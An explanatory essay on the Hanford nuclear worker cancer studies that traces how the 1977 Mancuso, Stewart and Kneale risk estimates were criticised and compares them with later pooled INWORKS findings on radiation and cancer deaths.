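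They used such differences to estimate "doubling doses", the amounts of radiation that would double a person's normal risk. The estimates were 12.2 rads for all cancers, 7.4 for pancreatic cancer and 0.8 for bone marrow cancers. A doubling dose of 12.2 rads means each rad raises the cancer rate by about 8%. An Academy review in 1980 put the increase at roughly 0.3%, so the Hanford estimate was more than 25 times higher.

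### What the critics found

The NRC commissioned a review by three researchers at the Mount Sinai medical school, *A Critical Evaluation of the Mancuso, Stewart, and Kneale Report* (Blum, Johnson and Mulvihill, 1979). Their main objection was that the Mancuso study looked only at workers who had died. Suppose a group of 1,000 exposed workers and a group of 1,000 unexposed workers each have 20 cancer deaths, but the exposed group has 80 deaths from other causes and the unexposed group has 100. Cancer then accounts for 20% of deaths in the exposed group and 17% in the unexposed group, even though radiation caused none of them. The calculation has to include the survivors to avoid this mistake.

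The averages were also misleading because a few men had very large doses. Among 24 people who died of two bone marrow cancers, the average dose was 4.11 rads, but half had received 0.035 rads or less. The study also had no information on smoking, even though lung cancer was the most common cancer in it.

Blum and colleagues then analysed the deaths. Cancer caused 20% of deaths among workers with no recorded dose and 22.5% among those in the highest dose group, a difference that chance could explain. They concluded that there was no convincing association between dose and cancer deaths. But their tables show that among people who died of lung cancer, the odds of having received more than 1 rad were 1.63 times those among people who died of causes other than cancer (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.26). Smoking might explain this, but they could not check.

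They couldn't properly repeat the original analysis either. The file they received listed doses at different intervals from those in the paper and contained more deaths. When they calculated the workers' ages at hiring, five came out as −15, −11, −1, 2 and 3. A recipient who checked the record before doing any statistics would have found these errors.

The contractors' own analysis was statistically stronger because it included living workers. Marks, Gilbert and Breitenstein, in *Cancer Mortality in Hanford Workers*, related deaths to everyone at risk. Ethel Gilbert continued the work, and Gilbert (1984), in *The Hanford Study*, compared each worker who died with others of the same age who were still alive at the time. Of 17 types of cancer, only multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, was significantly linked to dose. The link depended on three deaths. With 17 tests at the 5% level, the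 chance of at least one false alarm is about

$$1-0.95^{17}\approx 0.58$$

if the tests are independent.

Gilbert worked for a contractor with an interest in the result, but her paper explains the method in enough detail for others to check it. She also acknowledged how little the data could show. Her best estimate of the added risk for most cancers was slightly below zero, but the upper confidence limit was 3% per rem, ten times the accepted figure. The Hanford data therefore couldn't rule out a risk several times higher than the official one, though they were evidence against Mancuso's 8%.

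Several other groups failed to confirm the 1977 results. Each used a different method, so their agreement is good evidence that the 1977 method was at fault. It is much weaker evidence about whether the records were sound, because every group used Hanford's records. The Hanford Environmental Health Foundation (1978), another of the department's contractors, had collected those records since 1964.

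Mancuso, Stewart and Kneale revised their methods. In *Job related mortality risks of Hanford workers*, they took account of the dangers of different jobs and still found a cancer risk. Gilbert accepted that the newer analyses avoided most of the old problems but found new ones. For example, the three researchers classified each worker for the whole study period by the highest level of internal monitoring that the worker ever reached. Workers who died early had less time to reach a high level, which created an artificial link between radiation and death.

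### What larger studies found

The Department of Energy controlled access to the worker records until the early 1990s, when it handed its long-term health studies to the federal health department and began releasing data to outside researchers. This let scientists combine data from several sites. *The Risks of Making Nuclear Weapons* lists fourteen of the department's facilities, Hanford among them, where studies found higher death rates from cancer or other diseases. It also notes that some studies that combined sites found a link with dose.

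The best evidence now comes from INWORKS, which pools data on nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, including those at Hanford. David Richardson and colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 2023 on 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray, or 0.52% per rad.

| Source | Increase in cancer deaths per rad |
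|---|---|
| Mancuso, Stewart and Kneale, 1977 | 8.2% |
| Gilbert, Hanford, most cancers | Below zero, upper limit 3.0% |
| Academy review, 1980, most cancers | 0.3% |
| INWORKS, 2023, solid cancers | 0.52% (90% interval 0.27 to 0.77) |

INWORKS has no direct smoking records either, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly. Two-thirds of its workers were in France or Britain, so it is largely independent of the Hanford files. When the researchers looked only at doses below 10 rads, the estimate roughly doubled but became less certain. This counts against the old assumption that small doses spread over years do much less harm per rad.

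Mancuso was therefore right that doses within the legal limits could cause cancer, but the 1977 estimate was about 16 times too high. The early estimate for multiple myeloma was also too high. The three deaths in Gilbert's analysis had implied an increase of 96% per rad, but a 2024 INWORKS paper found an increase of about 1.6%, barely distinguishable from zero.

The 1977 study was also weaker evidence for that conclusion than its success might suggest. The 442 exposed men who died of cancer had received an average of 2.1 rads. At the INWORKS rate, radiation would have caused about 1% of those deaths, or about five. Chance alone makes a total of 442 vary by about 21, so the study could hardly have detected five extra deaths. Most of the difference it found probably came from chance, smoking or the way it compared deaths. Readers in 1977 should have judged the result not much more likely if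 low doses carried a small risk than if they carried none.

The overestimate of risk mattered to individual workers. Gilbert reported that risk estimates from a 1981 paper by the same three researchers had come up in compensation hearings. For a worker with cancer who had received 12.2 rads, the 1977 doubling dose implies a 50% chance that radiation was the cause, while the INWORKS figure implies about 6%.
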